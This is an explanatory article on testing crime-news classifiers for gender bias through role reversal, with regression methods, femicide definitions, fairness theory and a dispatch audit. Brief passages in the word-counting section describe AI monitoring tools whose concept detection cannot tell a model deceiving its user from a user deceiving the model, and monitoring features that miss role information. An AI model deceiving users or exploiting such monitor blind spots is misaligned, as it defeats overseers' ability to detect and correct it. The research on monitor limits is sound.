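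| Version | Log-odds | Score if p = −0.4, v = 1.0 | Score if p = v = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M→M | a | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F→M | a + p | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| M→F | a + v | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| F→F | a + p + v + i | 0.65 | 0.80 |

The reversal gap is (a + v) − (a + p) = v − p. The baseline a cancels, and the interaction i does not appear because neither version has two women.

With p = −0.4 and v = 1.0, the gap is 1.4, and the scores are 0.73 for M→F and 0.40 for F→M. The gap would also be 1.4 for a classifier with v = 1.4 and p = 0, whose score depends only on the victim's gender, and for one with v = 0 and p = −1.4, whose score depends only on the perpetrator's. In the last column of the table, p and v are equal, so the gap is zero, but the score still ranges from 0.50 with two men to 0.80 with two women.

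A role reversal alone therefore can't separate p from v, but the four-version design can. Subtracting the M→M score from the F→M score gives p, and subtracting it from the M→F score gives v. The F→F score can then be used to calculate i.

For couples, a role reversal avoids the change between straight and gay that comes with a single swap. Let s be the effect of a same-sex couple on the score, and suppose there is no other interaction. Changing the perpetrator to a woman then moves the score by p − s if the victim is a man, and by p + s if the victim is a woman. Averaging the two changes gives p and removes s. Averaging the two comparisons for the victim gives v in the same way. Sharma and colleagues also average two comparisons for each party, but they average the share of flips that favour women, so a same-sex effect may not cancel exactly.

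### Classifiers that only count words

Suppose a classifier ignores word order and adds a fixed amount to the log-odds for each word. "The man stabbed the woman" and "The woman stabbed the man" contain the same words, so the classifier must give them the same score, whatever it has learned about "man" and "woman". *A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin et al., 2026) makes the same point about tools that monitor AI systems. A tool that detects only the concepts "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" can't distinguish a model planning to deceive a user from a user planning to deceive a model.

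The scores match only if the report mentions both parties equally often and in matching ways. If each word for a woman adds w more to the score than the corresponding word for a man, and the report has m gender words for the perpetrator and n for the victim, then p = m·w and v = n·w, and the reversal gap is (n − m)·w.

The edited report about Daniel Price and his sister has six gender words for the perpetrator and three for the victim. With w = 0.2 and a = 0, the M→F version scores 0.65 and the F→M version 0.77. The classifier does not identify who was violent, but a tester might conclude from these scores that it rates violence by women as more serious.

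Two versions of a story may score differently even if each has the same number of male and female words. Reversing the roles turns "Daniel" and "sister" into "Rachel" and "brother", and the classifier may have learned a bigger difference between the names than between the family words. Some classifiers also count pairs of neighbouring words, such as "man stabbed" and "woman stabbed", which give them some clues about who did what.

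A tester can check whether the classifier is only counting gender words by writing a second set of reports in which more of these words refer to the victim than to the perpetrator. If so, the reversal gap should change sign.

### Can the classifier tell who harmed whom?

A zero gap may mean that a classifier treats the two stories alike, or that it can't distinguish them. How much this matters depends on the task. A classifier can find reports of partner violence without identifying which partner was violent, but it can't detect victim-blaming without identifying the victim.

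A tester can ask a prompted model who stabbed whom in each of the four versions. *ROLECUE* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, has two features that would help here. It includes sentences that name the person acted on before the person acting, as in "His sister was stabbed by Price", to catch a model that always picks the first person mentioned. It also presents each question with the two answers in both orders, in case the model tends to choose option A.

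A classifier trained only to produce one label can't answer questions. But a tester can give it two sentences with the same words and different correct labels, such as these:

> His wife stabbed him after a stranger had insulted her.

> A stranger stabbed him after his wife had insulted her.

Only the first text in the pair describes partner violence. If a classifier gives both texts the same label in many such pairs, a zero reversal gap is not evidence that it is fair.

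Word order can also be mistaken for role. In "The man stabbed the woman", the man is both the perpetrator and the first person named. Dawlah and colleagues separate the two by writing each event in several ways, so that each person appears in each role and each position. For crime reports, the sentences could be:

| | Man named first | Woman named first |
|---|---|---|
| **M→F** | The man stabbed the woman. | The woman was stabbed by the man. |
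| **F→M** | The man was stabbed by the woman. | The woman stabbed the man. |

Averaging the two scores in each row removes the effect of which gender is mentioned first. Word counting can't explain any remaining difference between the rows, because both rows contain the same words in total.

Older language models track roles only weakly. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2025) examined how four models, including BERT and Llama 2, represent sentences internally. All four represented "The lawyer saved the author" as more similar to "The author saved the lawyer" than to "The author was saved by the lawyer". People who rated such pairs judged the sentences with the same meaning to be more similar. The models did have some information about roles, and one component of BERT could distinguish matching from reversed roles with 79% accuracy, where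 guessing would give 50%. These models had been trained only to predict words, and Denning and colleagues note that training on role labels can teach models the task.

Some classifiers work from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) tested 29 embedding models with altered sentences, for example turning "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". In 21% of the role-swap cases, the altered sentence came out at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase did. A classifier that uses such an embedding may have little information about roles.

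More recent models do better. Dawlah and colleagues tested three open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. A simple statistical tool could be used to identify, from the models' internal activity, whether a person was acting or acted on, with almost perfect accuracy. Its accuracy was close to chance when it could use only the part of that activity that others had proposed for monitoring. Information can therefore be present in a model but unavailable to some of the processes that draw on the model, so a tester still has to check the classifier's answers.

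Models may also misread a story because it is unusual. In *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, Emura and Sugawara (2026) gave seven models sentences such as "The cocktail blended the bartender" and asked who did what. They selected models and sentence types that had scored well under normal conditions. When the models also had to solve sums scattered through the sentence, GPT-4o more often gave the plausible answer instead of the one in the text. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% correct. A woman stabbing a man is far less strange than a cocktail blending a bartender, and newer models would probably make fewer errors. But if a model read an F→M report as M→F, it would tend to give both versions the same label, which would hide a gender effect.

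The evidence closest to crime news comes from *Using LLMs to create analytical datasets* (2025), which used a GPT model to extract details from articles about violence in Colombia, after removing 59,380 articles that covered several events. In a manual check of 514 of the remaining articles, the model had misidentified or missed the groups involved in 18 (3.5%). That error rate is low, but it could matter if the gender effect is only one or two percentage points.

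Testers should report how often the model gets the roles right in each version, since errors confined to F→M reports can distort the gap. They can then recalculate the gap using only the reports where the model got the roles right in all four versions.

### One regression for all four versions

If a classifier returns scores, a tester can calculate p, v and i for each report by subtraction, then average each one across reports. Labels are harder to use because a single "yes" or "no" can't be turned into log-odds. McNemar's test works with labels, but it compares only two versions at a time.

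Two hundred reports in four versions give 800 labels, but these labels aren't independent. A report that mentions months of threats from a former husband will probably count as partner violence in every version, while a vague one about a "dispute" may not count in any.

Mixed-effects logistic regression handles this by giving each report its own starting point. Sharma and colleagues used it for their forum posts, with a separate regression for each language model. With a perpetrator and a victim in place of the writer and the other party, their formula becomes:

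> log-odds of the label = a + p·(woman perpetrator) + v·(woman victim) + i·(both women) + u

The new term u, called a random intercept, has one value per report, shared by all four versions. It is positive for reports that readily get the label and negative for those that don't. The regression assumes these values follow a bell curve centered on zero and estimates the curve's width.

Researchers usually convert the results to odds ratios by raising e to the power of each effect. An effect of v = 1.0 multiplies the odds of the label by 2.7, and p = −0.4 multiplies them by 0.67. Few labels can change even when the odds ratio is large. If a report starts with log-odds of −5, its chance of getting the label is 0.7%, and v = 1.0 raises that to only 1.8%. Testers should therefore also give the average change in percentage points.

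Researchers should test the reversal gap directly, as the difference v − p. Finding that v is significant and p isn't doesn't establish that the two differ.

The regression needs another term if each report appears with several sets of names. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which several models answer questions that come in groups. It recommends one random intercept for each group and one for each question within a group, because the second is what links the answers to the same question. In a role-reversal test, the report is the group and each set of names is a question within it. For the statistics program R, the formula would be:

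> label ~ perpetrator * victim + (1 | report) + (1 | report:names)

With random intercepts alone, the model still treats gender as having the same effect in every report. But the victim's gender might matter a lot in stabbings and hardly at all in quarrels over money. Random slopes allow p and v to vary between reports. Leaving them out can produce false positives when effects vary, according to *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, which uses this kind of regression for eye movements. Adding too many slopes makes real effects harder to detect, and the calculation may fail.

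Four yes-or-no answers per report give little information about slopes. A simpler safeguard is to draw whole reports at random from the set, with repeats allowed, recalculate v − p, and do this many times to see how much the result varies. This keeps all versions of a report together, so the calculation doesn't treat them as separate pieces of evidence. Dawlah and colleagues use the same method with their groups of related sentences.

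## When a changed answer is bias and when it follows the content

Even a large, statistically significant reversal gap may not be a mistake, because for some labels the two versions have different correct answers.

One way to build this into the score is to subtract the gap that a perfect classifier would have:

> excess gap = reversal gap − (correct score for M→F − correct score for F→M)

If both versions deserve the label, the difference between the correct labels is 0, so the excess gap equals the reversal gap. If only the M→F version deserves it, that difference is 1 and is subtracted from the reversal gap. A classifier that scores the M→F version 0.9 and the reversed version 0.3 then has a reversal gap of 0.6 but an excess gap of −0.4, so it separates the two stories too little.

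Most fairness tests count any difference in how groups are treated as bias, without discussing whether the difference could be justified. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness* and found that 32 are built on the assumption that groups should always get the same treatment. That assumption fails for a question about the US military draft, which applies only to men.

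### Four labels for one report

This invented report can carry several labels:

> A man stabbed his former girlfriend to death outside a supermarket on Tuesday evening. A month earlier she had told police that he had slapped her and threatened to kill her. Police arrested him at his home.

The correct answers for the four versions are:

| Label | M→F | F→M | M→M | F→F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence occurred | yes | yes | yes | yes |
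| Femicide | yes | no | no | depends on the definition |
| Gender-based violence against women | yes | no | no | yes |
| Severity of the slap, from 1 to 5 | disputed | disputed | disputed | disputed |

The label "violence occurred" is easy to judge. One person stabs another in every version, so any change in the label is an error. The same is true of "partner violence" if the definition covers all couples and former couples.

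Under Bello and colleagues' definition of femicide, the victim must be a woman, so a good classifier would change its "femicide" label on every pair that starts from a femicide. It is less clear whether the F→F version, in which a woman kills a woman, counts as femicide. The sociologist Diana Russell defined femicide as the killing of females by males, which excludes this case, while other definitions leave the killer's gender open.

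If an article uses the word "femicide", its F→M version would call a man's death a femicide. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, note that some edited texts describe no plausible event, so they leave the text unchanged and edit the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. For a role-reversal test, deleting "femicide" from all four versions is simpler.

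For "gender-based violence", whether a changed answer is bias depends on which definition the classifier is meant to follow. The Istanbul Convention, a Council of Europe treaty from 2011, defines gender-based violence against women as violence "directed against a woman because she is a woman or that affects women disproportionately". This definition requires a female victim but doesn't specify the perpetrator's gender. Partner killings affect women disproportionately, so the F→F version would normally count along with M→F. A classifier that follows the treaty should therefore show a large victim effect and no perpetrator effect. If it scores F→F lower than M→F, it has learned something that isn't in the definition. A role reversal alone wouldn't reveal this, because it compares M→F only with F→M, which should score low anyway.

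The European Commission uses a wider definition that covers violence against anyone because of that person's gender. A man can be a victim under this definition, but the news report would have to give some sign that he was attacked because of his gender. A tester who doesn't say which definition applies can't tell whether a "no" is correct or biased.

People who agree on the facts can still disagree about "severity". The report doesn't mention any injury from the slap. Because men are stronger than women on average, a reader might reasonably guess that a man's slap did more harm and that his threat was more frightening. Another reader might reply that a scale for grading acts should give the slap the same number whoever did it. Both views are defensible, but the first is about how much harm probably followed and the second is about how serious the described act was.

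A tester can check whether a gap in severity comes from guesses about injury by stating the same injury, such as a bruised cheek, in all four versions. The gap should shrink if those guesses caused it. If it doesn't, the classifier is probably reacting to gender in some other way.

For all these labels, the tester should write down the expected answers before running the classifier. It also helps to include some labels that should change and some that shouldn't. Wang and colleagues built their benchmarks this way. Each has 1,000 questions where the groups differ and 1,000 where they don't, and every question offers two groups and a "no difference" option. When the groups differ, they count how often the model picks the correct group, so a model that always answers "no difference" gets zero. A second measure penalises models that distinguish between groups when they shouldn't.

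Current models may treat the two versions alike even when the definition of femicide requires different labels. According to *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026), models often recognise relevant differences between groups but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it at the same time. Splitting the task into those two steps improved results across ten models and four benchmarks. For crime news, one could first ask the model which facts matter under the definition and then ask for the label.

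### Counterfactual fairness and pairs that should differ

Role-reversal tests borrow their logic from a definition by Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*. A decision about a person is fair, on their account, if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. They write this as:

> P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

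Here Ŷ is the prediction, A is the protected attribute, such as gender, and X is everything else observed about the person. The notation A←a′ means setting the attribute to a different value and letting everything it causes change too. Only background factors that the attribute doesn't influence stay fixed.

Their example is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by car colour alone overcharges members of that race, even though it doesn't use race. In a simple linear model, adding race to the formula solves the problem, because the insurer can then estimate how strongly a red car indicates aggression for each group.

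Changing only the customer's race in the corrected formula, while the car stays red, changes the price. The insurer would therefore fail a swap test but still satisfy Kusner and colleagues' definition, because in their counterfactual the choice of car may change along with race.

A word swap in a crime report is a much smaller change than the one in Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness, which also changes whatever the protected attribute causes. Had the attacker been a woman all her life, she might have used a different weapon or caused different injuries, or the attack might never have happened. Their most straightforward way to meet the definition is to use only facts that the protected attribute doesn't cause. A severity classifier that followed this rule strictly might have to ignore the injuries. A role-reversal test keeps the injuries fixed and checks whether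 the gender words alone change the score, so passing it doesn't make a classifier counterfactually fair in the original sense.

Garg and colleagues adapted the idea to text by requiring that the scores for a sentence and its edited version differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. But they excluded what they call asymmetric counterfactuals, pairs whose correct labels differ. For example, a toxicity classifier should be allowed to score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first is a common insult online.

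They also trained a toxicity classifier to ignore that difference by penalising it whenever its output changed with the identity word. The average gap almost disappeared, and overall performance barely changed. But among test comments with identity words, the new model missed 83 toxic comments that the original had detected. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had an asymmetric counterpart. The new model also corrected 20 of the original's mistakes, none of which involved an asymmetric pair.

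Applying the penalty only where the labels should match can still affect cases where they should differ. Garg and colleagues penalised differences only in non-toxic comments, where asymmetric pairs are rarer. The average gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029, because the model had come to represent the identity words in nearly the same way everywhere. Similarly, training a crime-news classifier with several labels to assign "violence occurred" equally for men and women might blur the distinction it needs for "femicide".

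### Is gender something an editor can swap?

The argument so far rests on the assumption that changing the gender words leaves the rest of the story as it was. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu reject this assumption. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act. On this view, detecting discrimination requires an account of what the racial categories mean in a society and a moral theory of fair treatment, so changing a person's race and watching the outcome is not enough.

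Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex. They start from a study of graduate admissions at Berkeley, which admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. The gap disappeared when researchers compared men and women within each department, because women more often applied to competitive departments. Causal models of the case treat sex and choice of department as separate variables, so that an analyst can change an applicant's sex while holding the department fixed.

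Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the two can't be separated so neatly. They compare sex with being Catholic. If believing in the resurrection and going to Mass are part of what Catholicism is, it makes little sense to hold them constant and ask what effect being Catholic has. Similarly, the association between men and mathematics is part of what being a man or a woman means in society today. Without such meanings, they argue, sex would be like having attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it wouldn't be the kind of discrimination that laws exist to prevent.

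*What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, a later paper by Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, applies the point to perception, which brings it closer to crime reports. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a society that believes in witches. An experimenter shows one audience a woman with a pointed hat and warts who moves her lips and waves a small stick. A second audience sees her make the same movements without the hat and warts. The first audience sees a witch casting a spell, while the second sees a lady talking to herself with a branch in her hand, so the experiment has changed the perceived act as well as the person.

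The crime-news equivalent would be a sentence such as "He waited outside her flat until she came home". Some readers will see a threat in that sentence but not in "She waited outside his flat until he came home". If they are right about what such behaviour means in their society, the two sentences describe different acts, and a classifier would be wrong to score them equally. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) similarly argues that the whole approach may depend on an incoherent theory of what social categories are.

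Garg and colleagues answer briefly that they change words in a text, which is a well-defined edit, and don't try to change anyone's identity. That shows the edit is possible, but it doesn't settle whether the two texts deserve the same label.

Weinberger (2023) offers a fuller reply in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. In the classic test of racial discrimination in hiring, researchers sent employers similar CVs under different names. Applicants with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. The researchers changed a signal of race rather than anyone's race, and the result is informative because employers treat names as a reliable signal.

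Weinberger illustrates this with an imaginary society from Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article. Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. An anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy behind the custom. But putting a cape on a commoner is still a good way to find out whether people treat Royals differently. Weinberger accepts that this test can't explain why the hierarchy exists or show whether it is wrong.

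Names and pronouns in a crime report are signals of this kind, so the reply applies to them too. The reply also allows for hard cases, one of which closely resembles the choice between a single swap and a role reversal. In that case, an employer fires a man for being married to a man. If only the employee's sex were different, she would be a woman married to a man and would have kept her job. If both spouses' sexes were different, she would be a woman married to a woman and would have lost it. The first comparison suggests sex discrimination, and the second suggests discrimination by sexual orientation. Weinberger agrees with Kohler-Hausmann that facts about the individual can't decide which comparison is right.

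In a 2020 decision quoted in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025), the US Supreme Court told courts to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". Applied to couples in crime reports, this rule would favour the single swap, although that swap also turns a straight couple into a gay one.

Mossé and colleagues try to keep causal tests while accepting that race and gender are social constructions. They treat each category as a summary of many lower-level features, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. Changing someone's race in a model then means changing some of those features, and the researcher must state which ones. For a crime report, that list would include names and pronouns. Testers can disagree openly about whether it should also include body size or a history of being afraid of a partner.

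In their later paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say that empirical tests of discrimination are possible if researchers state what they take the category to be and what they count as fair treatment. A role-reversal test can do this by starting from a written rule, such as "label any stabbing of a former partner as partner violence", and checking whether the classifier applies it equally to men and women. The objection then has little force against the label "violence occurred", because the rule refers only to the act. It remains a serious problem for severity, stalking and controlling behaviour, where the classifier also has to judge what an act means to the people involved.

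### May a classifier use the fact that most killers are men?

Most reported partner killings have a male perpetrator. Someone could therefore defend a lower score for F→M reports as statistically sound, because the classifier has only learned how often such cases occur.

The defence has some merit when the text leaves a fact out. If a report says only that a woman died at home and police arrested "a 40-year-old", guessing that the suspect is a man will usually be right. That guess may help a researcher estimate totals from thousands of incomplete reports. But if the question is what the report states, the correct answer is "unclear".

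BBQ, an existing bias test that Wang and colleagues adapted, has some questions that the text answers and some that it doesn't. In one item, two people enter a lawyer's office, one with a new briefcase and one in a wheelchair, and the model has to choose who couldn't understand the discussion. The text doesn't include the answer, so the model should choose "not enough info". In other items the text does include it, and a model that picks the stereotyped person when the text identifies the other one is following an expectation instead of the text.

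In a role-reversal test, the text states who attacked whom, but a base rate could still matter a little if reports sometimes name the wrong person. Suppose that men commit four in five partner killings and that one report in 1,000 reverses killer and victim. When a report names the woman as the killer, the odds that she did it are 999/4, or about 250 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. When a report names the man, the odds are 999 × 4, or about 4,000 to 1, which is a probability of 99.97%. The base rate can therefore justify a gap of less than half a percentage point, which is far too small to explain a fall from 0.9 to 0.6.

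The relationship between the two people may be missing even when their genders aren't. "A man killed a woman in a flat on Friday" doesn't say whether they were a couple. Here a classifier of partner violence might fairly use base rates, but the relevant rate is easy to get wrong. These invented numbers cover 200 killings that involve one man and one woman:

| | M→F | F→M |
|---|---|---|
| Partner or former partner | 80 | 20 |
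| Anyone else | 80 | 20 |

Men committed 80% of the partner killings, but partner killings make up half of both the M→F and the F→M cases, so the genders of killer and victim don't help predict whether they were partners. That most partner killers are men doesn't by itself justify any reversal gap. Anyone defending the gap would have to show that partner killings make up a larger share of M→F killings than of F→M killings.

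Even an accurate base rate may be unacceptable for some uses. Kusner and colleagues' definition rules out predictions that depend on group membership in this way, however accurate they are. A newspaper ranking or an official record needs to describe the case in the report, and other people's crimes aren't evidence about that case. The statistical guess is easier to defend in a tool that only decides which incomplete reports a person reads first.

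### When the correct answer is an opinion

Some crime-news systems predict how readers will perceive a text, so their predictions can only be checked against people's judgments. *Dead or Murdered?* (Minnema, Gemelli and colleagues, 2022) presents one for Italian reports of femicide. The same death can be described as "he killed her", "she was killed" or "a tragic incident", and the system was meant to measure how much responsibility each wording places on the killer.

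The sentences came from a collection of 2,734 articles about 937 femicides in Italy between 2015 and 2017. The final survey covered 400 sentences and 240 people, mostly students. Each person answered one of three questions about 50 sentences: what the sentence focuses on, what it presents as the cause of the death, or whom it blames. The choices included the murderer, an object such as a gun, and an emotion such as jealousy. The focus and blame questions also offered the victim as a choice.

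Grammar made a large difference to the focus on the murderer. On a scale from 0 to 5, sentences about killing scored 3.9 for this focus in the active voice, 1.9 in the passive, and 1.0 when they used only a noun such as "death". Average blame was 2.35 for the murderer and 0.49 for the victim.

The raters' own gender seems to matter too. Men gave an average of 2.75 for blame on the murderer and women gave 2.07. Women more often felt that a sentence blamed no one. Each question had about ten raters per sentence, roughly a third of them men, so the male average for a typical sentence comes from three or four people and the exact difference shouldn't be given much weight. Raters were also judging whom the sentence blames, not whom they blame themselves. On people's own views, Minnema and colleagues cite a 2018 Italian survey in which 56.8% of boys and 38.8% of girls thought a female victim of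 violence was at least partly responsible.

The team then trained models to predict the ratings. The best ones, versions of the language model BERT trained on Italian, explained about 45% of the variation overall. The strongest model explained 61% of the variation in blame on the murderer but only 24% in blame on the victim, the rating that matters most for detecting victim-blaming. A model that only counted words explained 49% of the variation in blame on the murderer and none of the variation in blame on the victim.

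Some of the most influential words in these models are also gendered. In the word-counting model, "moglie" (wife) and "uccise" (killed, in the feminine plural) raised the predicted blame on the murderer. Reversing the roles would change "uccise" to the masculine "uccisi" and a murdered wife to a murdered husband. The model was trained on sentences about murdered women, so it had almost no chance to learn what those masculine words signal about a victim. Minnema and colleagues advise against using their models on violence against anyone other than women. A gap on F→M reports would be a good reason to follow that advice, but it wouldn't show that the model works badly on the reports it was built for.

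A fair test of such a model requires human ratings for all four versions. The gap between the readers' ratings then replaces the correct gap in the excess-gap formula. If readers put 0.4 points more blame on the murderer in M→F sentences than in F→M ones, and the model predicts a difference of 0.7, its excess gap is 0.3.

A model that exactly reproduces the difference in how readers judge the two versions is accurate, but the readers may be biased. Whether that matters depends on the model's purpose. A researcher who wants to know how the public reads crime news needs the model to keep that difference. An editor who wants to remove excuses for violence needs the model to give the same phrase the same warning whether the killer is a man or a woman, even if most readers would notice the excuse in only one version.

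### Gender knowledge and gender bias inside a model

A developer who finds an unjustified gap may want to remove it without damaging the gender knowledge the model uses for labels such as "femicide". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) found that gender bias and gender knowledge are hard to separate. It used factual prompts, such as "The woman is nice, isn't", to test whether a model knows what "woman" means (the next word should be "she"). It compared these with stereotyped prompts, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't", which test whether the model assumes that nurses are women.

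They searched two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B, for the smallest network of components that reproduced at least 80% of the model's behaviour on each type of prompt. The networks for factual and stereotyped prompts overlapped heavily. In Llama, the network found using stereotyped prompts about a person's gender fully reproduced the model's performance on prompts where a pronoun indicated the gender.

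Veloso and Schütze then switched off the units that contributed most to the stereotyped answers. With 50 units off, Llama's average probability for the stereotyped answer fell from 68% to 47%, but the probability of the correct answer to factual prompts also fell, from 91% to 80%. The model had originally rated the correct answer most likely for every factual prompt, but with the units off it rated the opposite gender or a neutral word more likely in about one in ten.

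This treatment would look successful on a test that contains only stereotypes. A role-reversal test limited to labels that shouldn't change could also be misleading, because blurring the two genders tends to shrink the reversal gap too. Adding the label "femicide", or a question about the victim's gender, would reveal the damage.

The experiment covered small models, English text, and stereotypes about jobs and character traits. It is still unknown whether expectations about violent men and injured women are equally entangled with factual knowledge of gender, particularly in larger models.

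## Experiments with scenarios written for the test

Researchers who write their own scenarios can leave out details that complicate a gender swap in real reports, such as a pregnancy or a neighbour called Peter. In three studies from 2026, researchers did this and asked language models to prioritise emergency calls, to respond to people who had behaved badly, and to judge whether violence against a man or a woman could be justified. Only prioritising emergency calls is a classification task in the usual sense, and none of the texts resembles a newspaper article.

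### Emergency calls on a five-level scale

Many American police dispatchers rank calls with the Police Priority Dispatch System. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a five-level version. OMEGA (level 1) needs no officer, ALPHA (2) is routine, BRAVO (3) covers past crimes and possible dangers that nobody witnessed, DELTA (4) covers violence that is happening or has just happened, and ECHO (5) is for rare emergencies that need specialists. The researchers wrote transcripts of 911 calls in English, had an interpreter adapt them into Mandarin Chinese, and told 11 language models to answer with only the name of a level.

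Five of the 15 pairs of calls test gender, and the others test religious appearance and race. The table gives the average level for the female version minus the average for the male version, across all 11 models:

| Call | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger follows the caller home late at night | +0.267 | +0.368 |
| Screams next door, then bruises on a neighbour | +0.091 | +0.202 |
| A break-in at a laundry room, with only underwear stolen | no clear difference | +0.167 |
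| One person hits another in the street | 0 | 0 |
| An armed person takes hostages at a gym | no clear difference | no clear difference |

The top three calls concern a victim, and every clear difference gives the woman the higher priority. A gap of 0.267 is equivalent to about one answer in four moving up a level. The gap varied by model. On the followed-home call, six of the 11 models gave the woman a higher priority in English and seven did in Chinese, while none gave the man a higher priority in either language. DeepSeek had the largest gap, almost one and a half levels in Chinese.

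The instructions told the models to consider only what had happened, what was happening, and whether there was a suspect or immediate danger. Under a strict reading of these instructions, both callers should get the same level. A dispatcher might argue that a stranger who follows a woman at night is more likely to attack than one who follows a man. The same disagreement makes "severity" a difficult label for crime news. Guey and colleagues set no correct level for any call, so the gap could come from models overrating the danger to women, underrating the danger to men, or both.

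They describe the results for female perpetrators as mixed. The street assault and the gym call were meant to test whether models take violent women less seriously, and on average neither showed any sign of this. For the street assault, the gap was zero for every model in both languages. But the instructions define DELTA as the level for violence in progress, and the models chose it whether the attacker was a man or a woman. These calls are therefore a weak test of gender bias, because the instructions leave little room for it to appear.

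The same pattern held across all 15 pairs. The absolute gap averaged 0.015 levels in the six calls with violence in progress and 0.207 in the other nine. All 34 gaps of half a level or more were in those nine. Guey and colleagues conclude that demographic bias appears where a human dispatcher would have to use discretion.

Part of this contrast may come from the answer format. One-word answers, like labels based on a threshold, hide gender effects in clear cases and exaggerate them in close ones. Tests of crime-news classifiers should use scores where possible, and include many borderline reports if only labels are available.

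The average gender gap, ignoring direction, was also larger in Chinese (0.154 levels) than in English (0.079), and models with large gaps in one language often had small ones in the other. The interpreter also changed the street names, places and institutions to suit a Chinese setting, so the larger gap may be due to the setting as well as the language. Either way, results in English are a poor guide to a model's gender gap on Spanish or French news.

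### Thirty runs, ten greetings and one story

Guey and colleagues ran each version of a call through each model 30 times. To vary the wording, they put the story between an opening and a closing phrase, such as "Hi, can you hear me?" and "Okay, that is all." They used ten pairs of phrases, three times each. They set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero so that the model always produced the most likely word.

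At that setting, three runs with the same phrases should give the same answer. Guey and colleagues say the same, attributing the variation between runs to the phrases. But their t tests treat the 30 answers as separate observations, which counts each greeting three times. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses temperature zero as the limiting case to show why p-values become unreliable when repeats are counted as independent runs.

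Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, faced a larger version of the problem in a test of cultural values. They asked models 225 questions 30 times each at temperature zero, and the answers barely varied between repeats. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (roughly the square root of 30), so they analysed the 225 questions instead.

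In the dispatch audit, the corresponding factor is the square root of three, or about 1.7, if the three runs always agree, which is enough to change conclusions. A gap of 0.74 standard deviations, the size the audit was designed to detect, gives a p-value of about 0.006 with 30 runs per version and about 0.12 with ten. The repeats may not be identical, since hosted models aren't fully deterministic even at temperature zero. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 such runs produced 80 different texts, though a one-word answer leaves much less room for variation.

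The audit's test also ignores that the answers form pairs, because both versions of a call had the same greeting in each run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference within each pair, which usually gives a smaller standard error. Ignoring the pairing could therefore make some of the audit's p-values too large, although the triple counting makes them too small.

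The ten greetings count as ten observations for the claim that DeepSeek gives this particular call a higher priority when the caller is a woman, however the call begins. For a claim about how DeepSeek treats women who report being followed, there is only one observation, because all 30 runs use the same story. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies the stricter rule and treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as a single cluster.

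By that count, the gender part of the audit has five observations per model and language, and two of them had little chance of showing a gap. The other three lean towards women in Chinese, but three observations would all lean the same way by chance one time in four. The followed-home call gives stronger evidence if one counts models instead of runs. In English, six models favoured the woman and none favoured the man. Agreement this complete would happen by chance about 3% of the time if each model were equally likely to lean either way. In Chinese, with seven models, the figure is under 2%. Models learn from overlapping texts, so they aren't fully independent either, but extra runs can't inflate this result. The evidence covers several models but only one story.

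Repeats that vary little also distort effect sizes. The gap for Baidu's ERNIE on the English followed-home call was 0.933 levels, or 5.2 standard deviations. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) warns that effects look inflated when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, because the standard deviation is then tiny. The figure of 5.2 mostly reflects how little the answers changed with the greeting, so the gap in levels is easier to interpret.

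More stories would have been a better use of computing time than more runs. The gender part of the audit collected 6,600 answers. The same number would have covered 75 stories in all four gender combinations, with one run of each version per model and language. However, writing and translating 75 stories takes far more work than repeating runs.

### Conflicts with blank roles

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, put much more effort into the stories. Their test, GAMA-Bench, has 1,298 conflicts. Several language models wrote the plots, using the placeholders [AGGRESSOR] and [VICTIM] for the people. A different model then checked that each plot was realistic, gave no hints of gender, had the intended severity, and put the aggressor clearly in the wrong. A model turned the plots that passed into first-person posts narrated by the aggressor. Experts removed the unnatural posts,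 and the team then filled in the genders.

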